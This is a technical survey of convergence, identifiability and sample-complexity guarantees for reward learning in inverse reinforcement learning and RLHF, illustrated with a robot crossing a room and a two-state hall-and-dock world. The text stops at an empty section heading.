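# Theoretical convergence and robustness guarantees for learned reward functions in reinforcement learning

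## What a reward-learning guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a chatbot, learns to act to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Someone has to specify that reward, which is easy for a board game but hard for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) warned in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that a simple hand-written formula will often produce behaviour that scores well without satisfying anyone's preferences. Reward learning replaces this formula with a reward function inferred from human feedback. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from an expert's demonstrations. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers of large language models use widely, learns a reward from people's comparisons and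 then trains the agent on it.

A learned reward is an estimate, and an agent that maximises it may do something its owner never wanted. This risk leads theorists to look for proofs, but they use the words "convergence" and "guarantee" for quite different statements. Telling these statements apart requires some notation.

### Returns, occupancy and regret

The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state, a distribution $\mu_0$ over starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its discounted return is

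$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A robot must cross a room from the door to a charging dock. It can go over a rug, which takes two moves, or over the tiles, which takes three. Reaching the dock earns a reward of 10 and ends the task. Stepping onto the rug gives a reward of $-3$, because the owner dislikes wheel marks. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the tile route has a return of $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$ and the rug route has a return of $-3 + 0.9 \times 10 = 6$. The regret of a policy is the true return of the best policy minus its own true return, so the rug route has a regret of 2.1.

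The occupancy measure records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state and action:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a), \qquad J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a) = \langle d^\pi, r\rangle.$$

On the tile route, the three moves have occupancies 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and only the last earns a reward, so the return is again 8.1. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the identity is useful because it splits evaluation into a step that does not involve the reward and a step that is linear in it. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every reward.

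Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the next state $s'$. Averaging over $s'$ turns such a reward into an equivalent $r(s,a)$, but the two are equivalent only for one set of transition probabilities, so the difference between them matters once the environment changes. Other papers fix a number of steps $H$ and drop the discount. Much of the theory of RLHF treats each prompt to a language model as a separate one-step problem, called a contextual bandit, in which the response is the action.

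### From feedback to reward

Demonstrations are records of what an expert did in each state. In a pairwise comparison, a person looks at two pieces of behaviour and says which is better. Comparisons suit tasks that people can judge but not perform, such as steering a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and the contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer.

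Neither kind of record contains a reward, so to infer one, the learner must assume a behavioural model that links the person's reward to the choices observed. The oldest assumption is that the expert is optimal, $\pi_E \in \arg\max_\pi J(\pi)$, so an expert in the room always takes the tiles. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from this assumption and characterises every reward under which a given policy is optimal.

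People make mistakes, so Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the likelihood of an action grow exponentially with its value. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The Boltzmann-rational expert follows

$$\pi_E(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q^*(s,a'))},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable expert. With $\beta = 1$ the gap of 2.1 at the door sends the expert over the tiles 89% of the time.

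The maximum-causal-entropy expert comes from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. This expert maximises return plus a bonus, weighted by $\alpha$, for keeping its choices random, and acts only on what it has seen so far. The resulting policy is

$$\pi_E(a \mid s) \propto \exp(Q_\alpha(s,a)/\alpha), \qquad Q_\alpha(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp(Q_\alpha(s',a')/\alpha)\Big].$$

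This looks like the Boltzmann formula, and in the plain room with $\alpha = 1$ it gives the same 89%. The models differ when there are later choices to make. Suppose the tile route has a table that the robot can pass on either side at equal cost. The optimal values do not change, so the Boltzmann expert still takes the tiles 89% of the time. The entropy bonus adds $\log 2$ to the value of that spot, so the maximum-causal-entropy expert now takes them 94% of the time. A learner who assumes the wrong model would misjudge how much the owner dislikes the rug, even with flawless data.

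For comparisons the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one option equal the difference in reward. For two trajectories $\xi_1, \xi_2$ with total rewards $G(\xi_1), G(\xi_2)$,

$$\Pr(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \frac{e^{G(\xi_1)}}{e^{G(\xi_1)} + e^{G(\xi_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(\xi_1) - G(\xi_2))}}.$$

Christiano and colleagues sum rewards over a clip without discounting, which gives the tile route a score of 10 and the rug route a score of 7. The formula then predicts that the owner prefers the tiles 95% of the time. They also found it helpful to assume that people answer at random one time in ten, since people still make mistakes when the right answer is obvious, and this lowers the figure to 91%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons of this kind can identify only differences in reward, not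 its absolute level. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, valued because it gives a tractable likelihood.

### Five claims under one word

Some theorems guarantee that the feedback determines the reward. They cover an ideal case in which the learner receives the exact choice probabilities and the theorist works out the feasible set, which contains every reward that could have produced them. Suppose a robot can reach its dock over tiles or over a rug, and its owner picks the tiles in exactly 95.3% of comparisons. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the penalty for crossing the rug must be 3.

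Real logs contain a finite number of labels. Suppose this one has 20 comparisons between rug and tiles. With probability 0.38 the owner favours the tiles in all 20, and then the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated penalty for the rug increases without limit. If every later comparison is between the tile route and bumping into a wall, even a million entries will not correct the rug estimate. The estimate then does not approach the true reward as data grow, even though the exact probabilities determine that reward. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that the maximum-likelihood estimate converges for rewards linear in known features. They confine the parameters to a bounded set, which rules out an infinite estimate, and they measure error in a norm weighted by the comparisons in the data. A mistake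 about a rug that appears in 20 comparisons out of a million adds very little to the error measured this way.

A program also has to find the reward estimate, which is defined as the maximiser of a likelihood. The problem in Ziebart and colleagues' method is convex, so standard gradient methods reach the maximum-likelihood weights. Ramachandran and Amir prove that their sampling algorithm gets within $\varepsilon$ of the probability distribution over rewards implied by the data and the prior. It does so in a number of steps of order $N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$, for $N$ states, a uniform prior and suitably scaled rewards. This $\varepsilon$ does not measure how close that distribution is to the owner's real preferences. Neither proof covers a neural network that scores camera images of the room. Its training can stall at weights that give the rug and the tiles the same reward, even when the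 maximiser of the likelihood would have given the rug the correct reward. This is why Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give separate guarantees for sample complexity, the amount of data that suffices, and iteration complexity, the number of computing steps.

Even a perfectly computed estimate can yield a bad policy. Suppose a third route, behind the sofa, appears in only one comparison and happens to win it. Its estimated reward is far too high, so a robot that maximises estimated reward will take that route. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with just four actions in which the greedy policy for the maximum-likelihood reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every sample size above one. In such cases the data have poor coverage, meaning that they poorly represent the states and actions that the evaluated policy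 will visit. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means judging a policy by the lowest value that remains plausible given the data. A pessimistic robot gives the sofa route a low value because so little is known about it.

However, good behaviour does not require a correct reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm performs close to the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Because $J(\pi) = \langle d^\pi, r\rangle$, a robot that reproduces the expert's occupancy measure earns the expert's return whatever the reward is. So a claim does not always depend on the one before it.

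The remaining claim is that the result still holds under wrong assumptions, corrupted data or a changed environment. Sometimes the reward estimate can be wrong without changing the robot's behaviour. Say the owner answers at random one time in ten and the learner fits a plain Bradley-Terry model that ignores this. With unlimited data, the estimated rug cost converges to about 2.3 instead of 3, but the robot still takes the tiles because it does so for any cost above 0.9. If the owner instead follows Bradley-Terry exactly, an adversary who chooses which rug-versus-tiles labels to flip must flip about 24% of them to push the estimate below 0.9 and put the robot on the rug. This tolerance for error may not carry over to other problems. Skalse and Abate find that even mild errors about the discount factor or the transition probabilities can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

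A change of environment can expose an error in the learned reward that was harmless before. If demonstrations from an optimal expert led the learner to a rug penalty of 30 instead of the true 3, the error would do no harm in the original room, because both values favour the tiles. But if a cabinet then blocked the tiles, the robot should cross the rug, for a true return of $-3 + 9 = 6$. Under the learned reward that route is worth $-30 + 9 = -21$, so the robot would stay at the door, pushing at the cabinet forever, and earn 0, a regret of 6. Skalse and Abate prove that, for optimal, Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy experts, ambiguity in the reward is harmless in the environment where it was learned, but the reward may not transfer to a new one. Demonstrations from several environments can help. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut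 and colleagues (2026) choose which dynamics to collect demonstrations under, and bound the data needed to learn a reward that transfers to any dynamics.

### Reading "with probability 1 − δ"

Most finite-sample results are PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees, which have the form "with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ after $n$ samples".

The probability is over the random draw of the data. If a hundred laboratories each gathered $n$ fresh comparisons from the same owner, then with $\delta = 0.05$ we should expect at least 95 of them to end up within $\varepsilon$, but no laboratory could tell from the theorem whether it was one of them. The guarantee doesn't give the probability that a particular learned reward is right, which would require a prior over rewards, as in Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian approach.

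The meaning of $\varepsilon$ varies between papers. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026), it is the gap between a policy's value and the best possible value, so the rug route would count as acceptable at $\varepsilon = 2.5$. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it bounds the distance between the true set of feasible rewards and the estimated set. Zhu and colleagues have one bound for the reward parameters and another for the policy. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) bounds regret over many rounds of online learning rather than the loss of one finished policy. Skalse and Abate object to measuring reward error by ordinary Euclidean distance, because two rewards can be very dissimilar even when that distance is small.

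As for $n$, Steier offers a template, explicitly a reading aid and not a theorem, that fits nearly every bound in his survey:

$$n \approx \text{coverage} \times \text{structure} \times \text{poly}(H) \times \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} \times \log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The coverage factor grows as the data represent the target policy less well, and "structure" stands for the complexity of the problem, such as the number of states or features. Halving the error $\varepsilon$ takes four times the data, while cutting the failure probability $\delta$ from 5% to 0.5% takes less than twice as much. The increase for a smaller $\delta$ can be slighter still. In Zhu and colleagues' result, the parameter error is at most $C\sqrt{(d + \log(1/\delta))/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the language model LLaMA 7B, and with $d$ that large, the same cut in $\delta$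 raises the required $n$ by less than a tenth of a percent. Theorists seldom give the value of $C$, which in this simplified form of the bound includes a factor that can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards. An engineer can therefore use such a formula to see how the error shrinks as data accumulate, but rarely to work out how many comparisons to collect.

These guarantees hold only when the theorem's assumptions are met. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, for instance, assumes a finite class of candidate preference models that contains the true one. Steier advises checking such assumptions first and warns that applying bounds for linear models to arbitrary deep-network features can produce misleading confidence. If the owner minds the rug only on rainy days and the robot's features include nothing about the weather, none of the candidate rewards is the true one,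 so the theorem does not apply, however large $n$ is.

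## What feedback can reveal about the reward

Even with unlimited data and a correct behavioural model, feedback usually identifies a person's reward only partially, because different rewards can lead to the same choices. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere gives every policy the same return, so every policy is optimal and the reward fits the demonstrations of any optimal expert.

In a task that never ends, any constant reward makes all policies equally good, because a reward of $c$ at every step gives every policy a return of $c/(1-\gamma)$. In a task that ends, adding a constant to the reward can change which policy is best. In the room with the rug, the tile route is one move longer, so subtracting 3 from the reward for each move lowers its return from 8.1 to $-0.03$ but lowers the rug route's return only from 6 to 0.3, and the robot should now cross the rug. This is why *Learning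 Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, treats constant shifts as harmless only when the episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled.

### Rewards that rank all policies alike

Three changes to a reward never alter which of two policies is better. Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same $c > 0$. Potential shaping takes any function $\Phi$ of the state, the potential, and adds $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$.

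Redistribution over next states turns a reward $R_1$ into a reward $R_2$ by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}[R_2(s,a,s')] = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}[R_1(s,a,s')].$$

Potential shaping does not change which policies are optimal, because its terms cancel. The agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on entering state $s'$ and loses $\Phi(s')$ on leaving it one step later, which discounting reduces to $\gamma\Phi(s')$. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent cannot influence its starting state.

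A world with two states, a hall and a dock, shows how different the rewards can look. In each state the robot can stay or move to the other, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The original reward is 1 for each step the robot stays at the dock and 0 otherwise. In this example, $\Phi(\text{hall}) = 0$ and $\Phi(\text{dock}) = 10$.

| State and action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, stay | 0 | $0 + 0 - 0 = 0$ |
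| Hall, move | 0 | $0 + 9 - 0 = 9$ |
| Dock, stay | 1 | $1 + 9 - 10 = 0$ |
| Dock, move | 0 | $0 + 0 - 10 = -10$ |

Shaping doesn't change how the robot's behaviors rank. A robot that starts in the hall, goes to the dock and stays there has a return of 9 under both rewards. If it stays in the hall, or shuttles back and forth forever, it gets 0 under both. For a robot that starts at the dock, shaping lowers every return by 10. Yet someone reading the shaped column would think that the owner likes arrivals, dislikes departures and doesn't care about time at the dock.

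As an example of redistribution, suppose the wheels slip, so that a move from the hall reaches the dock only 80% of the time. A reward of 1 for arriving and $-4$ for slipping averages to zero, so every policy has the same expected return as it would with a reward of zero for both outcomes.

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. The identity $J(\pi) = \langle d^\pi, r\rangle$ helps explain why, because it makes a policy's return linear in its occupancy measure. Two linear functions that rank all occupancy measures alike must agree on them up to a positive factor and a constant. Occupancy measures satisfy one linear equation per state, which sets the visits to the state equal to the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it. A reward that adds the same constant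 to every policy's return is a weighted sum of these equations, with one weight for each state, and the weights are a potential. In an endless task, adding $c$ to every reward is shaping with $\Phi = -c/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere. In the room this fails because the potential has to be zero where the task ends.

### What an optimal expert leaves open

The feasible set of an optimal expert is larger than this, and it has an explicit form. Let $V(s)$ be the expert's expected return from state $s$ under some candidate reward, and $Q(s,a)$ the expected return from taking action $a$ first and then doing as the expert does. By definition $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$. The difference $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is the advantage of the action. As *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out, a reward is feasible exactly when the advantage is zero for the actions that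 the expert uses and zero or negative for the others. Solving for $r$ gives

$$r(s,a) = -A(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{\pi_E(a \mid s) = 0\} + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')],$$

where $A(s,a)$ can be any non-negative numbers and $V$ any function of the state. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the version for a fixed number of steps, with a separate $A$ and $V$ for each step.

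$A(s,a)$ is the loss from taking an action that the expert never takes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) interprets $-A$ as the expert's advantage function. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for actions the expert never takes and 0 for those it does, so the loss applies only to unused actions. The remainder, $V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$, is potential shaping with $\Phi = -V$, averaged over next states. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also interprets it as potential shaping.

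In the two-state world, the expert moves to the dock and stays. Under the original reward, $V$ is 9 in the hall and 10 at the dock, and the losses are 0.9 for staying in the hall and 1.9 for leaving the dock. The formula then returns the original rewards, for instance $-0.9 + 9 - 8.1 = 0$ for staying in the hall. If the loss for staying in the hall is raised from 0.9 to 9, the reward for that action falls to $-8.1$ and the expert is still optimal. But a robot that never leaves the hall now has a return of $-81$, while one that shuttles forever still has 0. Under the original reward, the two were equally good. An optimal expert's behavior shows which actions are worse but not by how much. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in a world with one state and two actions, there are always rewards with the same optimal policies that rank the other policies differently.

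The formula also allows $A = 0$, so it does not rule out the zero reward. Requiring $A > 0$ for every unused action would rule it out and make the expert's policy the only optimal one, as *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes. Whether the learner can justifiably require this depends on the expert. An expert who always passes a table on the left may think the right side is worse or may just have a habit. Skalse and Abate show that the data determine the set of optimal policies only if the expert takes every optimal action at least sometimes and the learner knows this.

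The reward is harder to infer in states that the expert never enters. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that the reward there can be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make entering those states worthwhile.

### What noisy choices add

An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. Consider the maximum-causal-entropy expert, who values randomness with weight $\alpha$. Write $V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a \exp(Q_\alpha(s,a)/\alpha)$. The formula for this expert's policy rearranges to $\alpha \log \pi_E(a \mid s) = Q_\alpha(s,a) - V(s)$, and therefore

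$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

This is the earlier formula with the unknown losses replaced by something the learner can observe. Only $V$ remains free, so the reward is identifiable up to potential shaping, a result that *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces back to econometric work from 2002. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the action probabilities depend only on differences between the values of the actions in a state, so adding the same amount to every value leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, except for behaviour that has probability zero under the expert.

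The Boltzmann-rational expert narrows the set equally far. With $\beta = 1$, it moves from the hall to the dock 71% of the time and stays at the dock 87% of the time. The log-odds of these choices are 0.9 and 1.9, which equal the losses that an optimal expert's behaviour would not reveal. This inference requires knowing how noisy the expert is. Doubling both the reward and $\alpha$ leaves the behaviour unchanged, so without a known noise level, the scale of the reward cannot be determined either. If the reward may depend on the next state, redistribution adds to the ambiguity for both experts.

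Comparisons can reveal more, since exact Bradley-Terry probabilities give exact differences in return. Skalse and colleagues work out what these differences determine about the reward when returns are discounted. If people compare whole trajectories from the possible starting states, the probabilities determine the reward on every transition those trajectories can reach, up to shaping by a potential that has the same value at every starting state. If people also compare fragments of any length, including a single step against an empty fragment, the probabilities determine the reward of every possible transition. The empty fragment has a return of zero, so it supplies the absolute level that comparisons normally lack.

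Few annotators will judge whether one step across a rug is better than no step at all. When all the clips have the same length, a constant added to the reward for every step cancels out of every comparison, so the learner cannot detect it. In the room example, adding $-3$ per step was enough to make the robot cross the rug. A learned reward can therefore reproduce every comparison of equal-length clips and still lead the robot to take the wrong route once the robot can end the task early.

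Comparisons without mistakes would reveal less about the reward than comparisons with Boltzmann noise. An owner who always picks the better trajectory reveals which trajectories have higher reward, but not how much higher. Suppose the owner prefers a full charge to a half charge and a half charge to none. Whether the robot should take a certain half charge or an even chance of full or none depends on how much better each step up is, which the order doesn't show. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons provide this extra information because of the precise shape of Boltzmann noise, and that many other kinds of noise would not, so the inferred differences in reward are only as trustworthy as the assumption about how people make mistakes.

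### When the ambiguity matters

This ambiguity is not necessarily a problem. Skalse and colleagues consider it acceptable for a given use if any two rewards that would have produced the same feedback also give the same result in that use. Ambiguity from potential shaping is acceptable for planning in the environment where the feedback came from, because shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies. The larger feasible set of an optimal expert is acceptable for finding an optimal policy, provided that the expert shows every optimal action, but not for comparing two mediocre policies, such as staying in the hall and shuttling.

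Planning in an environment with different dynamics is riskier. Suppose the shaped reward from the table is attached to states and actions, so that, for example, choosing "move" in the hall earns 9. The robot is then rewired so that in the hall "move" leaves it where it is and "stay" takes it to the dock. The original and shaped rewards were interchangeable before this change, but now they lead to different behavior. Under the original reward, the robot should choose "stay" in the hall and remain at the dock, for a return of 9. Under the shaped reward, it does best to choose "move" in the hall forever, collecting 9 each time, and its true return is 0.

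Attaching the 9 to arriving at the dock instead would help, because shaping written in terms of the next state preserves the ranking under any transition probabilities. But once the reward may depend on the next state, redistribution causes a new problem. In the original hall, choosing "move" never left the robot where it was, so the feedback places no limit on the reward for that event. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities differ between the two environments, even slightly, a reward can fit the original feedback and still have any expected values at all in the new environment. Skalse and Abate show that a change in the discount factor also removes the guarantee in any environment where actions have consequences.

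### Choosing one reward

A planner needs a single reward, so most algorithms add a rule for picking one. The original rule was maximum margin, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as requiring the expert's total reward to exceed that of any other policy by some margin. This excludes the constant reward. The review also reports an old objection that the rule assumes the demonstration is clearly better than every alternative, which is often untrue of real demonstrations. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which a slight change in the transition probabilities leaves no reward that satisfies a fixed margin.

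A wide margin is also not evidence of a strong preference. An optimal expert who chooses the tiles over the rug shows only that the rug penalty is at least 0.9. A rule that maximizes the margin will raise the penalty to the highest value the programmer allowed. If that value was 30, this produces the reward that left the robot pushing at a cabinet when the tiles were blocked.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use a related rule for imperfect demonstrators. They keep every reward under which each demonstrator's shortfall from the optimum is within a stated limit, then choose the one that maximizes the gap between the demonstrators' average return and that of a baseline policy. This choice is clearly justified when the baseline is much worse than the demonstrators, as an untuned language model might be. The method also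 requires a shortfall limit for each demonstrator, which in practice may be a guess.

Entropy methods shrink the feasible set itself by replacing the optimal expert with a noisy one. Any reward that remains is good enough for planning in the same environment if the noise model is right, but may not be if demonstrators make systematic mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested this with five simulated demonstrators for a small language model, each able to use only one of five arithmetic tools and wrong about the rest. A maximum-entropy fit ranked the correct answer above a slightly wrong one only 32% of the time. A constant reward would have scored 50%, and their own method averaged 70%. The fit rewards whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared errors.

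Even with the right noise model, the potential is undetermined, so the learner has to fix it by convention. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* describes one option, the log-policy reward $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, which amounts to setting $V = 0$ in the formula above when $\alpha = 1$. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule. Economists often fix the reward of one reference action in each state instead. In the two-state world with the Boltzmann expert, setting the reward for "stay" to zero in both states produces the shaped reward in the table, which failed after the rewiring. Setting the rewards for "stay" in the hall and "move" at the dock to zero recovers the original reward. The demonstrations fit both conventions equally well, and the second works only because this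 owner's reward for those two actions happens to be zero.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose using the centroid, or average, of the feasible set. Because return is linear in the reward, planning with the average reward gives the policy with the lowest average regret over the set. This is less optimistic than picking any feasible reward and less cautious than planning for the worst one. The feasible set is unbounded, so the average depends on the bounds one chooses. Many weight all rewards between $-1$ and 1 equally, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this makes some expert policies more likely than others before any data are observed. They instead limit the size of $V$ and $A$, which gives all deterministic policies equal weight.

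The centroid then has a simple form. For an optimal expert, $V$ ranges symmetrically around zero, so it averages to zero, and every unused action has the same average loss. After rescaling, the reward in each visited state is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other. For the maximum-causal-entropy expert, the centroid is again the log-policy reward. For the Boltzmann expert, it is the logarithm of the ratio of each action's probability to that of the most likely action.

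Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning with the centroid in the original environment yields a policy that is optimal under the true reward if the behavioural model is right, but they make no such claim for new environments. They do not assume that real rewards follow their weighting, and the weighting may no longer treat policies evenly when the dynamics change. In their simulations on a small grid with reversed controls, the centroid mostly made the robot repeat the expert's actions. Repeating those actions can fail, as it does in the rewired hall. Choosing "move" forever earns 1 per step, a total of 10, while going to the dock and staying there earns $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the robot never leaves the hall. Averaging cannot determine whether the owner values the command or the dock, but demonstrations from a second environment might.

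## How many demonstrations are needed

A real learner has finite data instead of exact probabilities, so it must estimate which actions the expert uses and where each action leads. An error in either estimate changes which rewards look feasible. In most of the theory, learning how the environment behaves takes far more data than learning what the expert does.

### Estimating the whole feasible set

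Many rewards explain the same behaviour, so *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the whole feasible set the target of estimation. Tasks last $H$ steps, and rewards lie between $-1$ and 1 and may differ from step to step. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference at any state, action and step. The Hausdorff distance extends this to sets:

$$D(\mathcal R,\hat{\mathcal R})=\max\Big\{\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\inf_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\|r-\hat r\|_\infty,\ \ \sup_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\inf_{r\in\mathcal R}\|r-\hat r\|_\infty\Big\}.$$

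The distance is the largest gap between any reward in either set and the nearest reward in the other set. If the true set contains rug penalties from 0.9 to 30 and the estimated set contains those from 1 to 30, the distance is 0.1. If gaps were measured in only one direction, a useless estimate could have a distance of zero. An estimate containing every possible reward would leave nothing out, and one containing only the zero reward would include nothing false.

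An algorithm meets the PAC requirement if $D(\mathcal R,\hat{\mathcal R})\le\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Every reward in the estimated set then lies within $\varepsilon$ of a feasible one, and planning with the estimated reward loses at most $2H\varepsilon$ under that feasible reward. With $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the loss is at most 2, where returns range from $-10$ to 10. However, that feasible reward may not be the owner's. The estimated set also contains a reward close to the owner's, but the learner cannot tell from the guarantee which one it is. The paper leaves open how its bound relates to the error of a single reward chosen by a rule such as maximum margin.

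### Why small errors stay small

No amount of data would help if a tiny error in the transition probabilities could move the feasible set a long way. The paper rules this out with a Lipschitz theorem, which bounds the movement of the set by a constant times the error in the estimates:

$$D(\mathcal R,\hat{\mathcal R})\le\frac{2\rho}{1+\rho},\qquad \rho=\max_{s,a,h}\,(H-h+1)\Big(\big|\mathbf 1\{\pi_E=0\}-\mathbf 1\{\hat\pi_E=0\}\big|+\|p_h-\hat p_h\|_1\Big).$$

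Here $p_h$ gives the probabilities of the next state at step $h$, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute errors over all next states.

The proof uses the explicit form of the feasible set, in which a value function $V$ and a table of losses determine each reward. It takes any feasible reward, keeps its $V$ and its losses, and replaces the true transitions and expert policy with the estimates. The new reward is feasible for the estimated problem. Its difference from the old one is the sum of two terms. The first is the error in the expected next value, which can be as large as the remaining number of steps times the transition error. The second is any loss attached to an action that the estimate wrongly counts as used or unused. The new reward may fall outside the range from $-1$ to 1, so the proof shrinks it slightly, which at most doubles the difference.

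Suppose the estimated transitions are off by 0.01 in total at the first of ten steps and there are no other errors. Then $\rho=0.1$, and the feasible set moves by at most 0.18. The formula does not depend on how often the expert takes an action, because an optimal expert takes only optimal actions. But a mistake about whether the expert ever takes an action at the first step makes $\rho$ at least 10 and the bound at least 1.8. Such a bound is almost uninformative when no two rewards can differ by more than 2.

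### Four billion samples

The paper assumes a generative model, meaning a simulator that the learner can set to any state, action and step to see a sampled next state and an expert action. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, it proves that on some problems every PAC algorithm needs a number of samples of order

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+S\Big).$$

With $H=10$, $S=100$, $A=4$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the fraction is 40 million and the bracket is $3+100$, which gives about 4 billion samples, ignoring constant factors. The number of states contributes the most, a factor of about 10,000, because it appears in both the fraction and the bracket. The horizon contributes a factor of 1,000 and the accuracy a factor of 100. As usual, the confidence level has little effect, since it adds only the 3 in the bracket.

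A rough calculation explains the formula. After $n$ samples of one action in one state, the total error in the probabilities of $S$ next states is about $\sqrt{S/n}$, and the error in the reward can be $H$ times larger. Setting $H\sqrt{S/n}=\varepsilon$ gives $n=H^2S/\varepsilon^2$, or a million samples for each of the $SAH=4{,}000$ combinations of state, action and step. For one fixed reward, 10,000 samples per combination would be enough, because the learner would need only the average of one value function over next states. The extra factor of $S$ comes from requiring accuracy for every feasible reward at once. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the learner can pool samples across steps, which removes a factor of $H$ and lowers the total from 4 billion to about 400 million.

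The lower bound comes from problems designed to be hard to tell apart. In one family, the expert's action leads to many next states with equal probability, while each other action makes some of those states slightly more likely and the rest slightly less likely. The number of possible patterns of these shifts grows exponentially with the number of states, and different patterns give clearly different feasible sets, so the learner has to identify the correct pattern.

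A simple algorithm, uniform sampling, matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. In each round it samples every combination of state, action and step once, updates its estimates and computes an error bound, and it stops when the bound falls below $\varepsilon$. Its upper bound on the number of samples can still be far larger than the lower bound, because only their growth rates match. The lower bound includes a factor of 1/1024 and holds for $H\ge12$ and $\delta\le1/32$, so the example above falls just outside its range. With $H=12$ and $\delta=0.03$, the hardest problem needs at least 1.5 million samples, and uniform sampling needs at most about 620 billion.

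Almost none of these samples are used to learn the expert's policy. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state and step, one query for each state and step reveals the whole policy. That takes 1,000 queries in the example, and a learner that already knew the transition probabilities would need no other samples. If the expert alternates between equally good actions, the learner needs more queries because it may miss a rare action. The paper therefore assumes a known minimum probability for every action the expert uses. If that minimum is 1%, some problems require at least 37,000 queries, and the number grows without limit as the minimum approaches zero.

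### A restriction that breaks continuity

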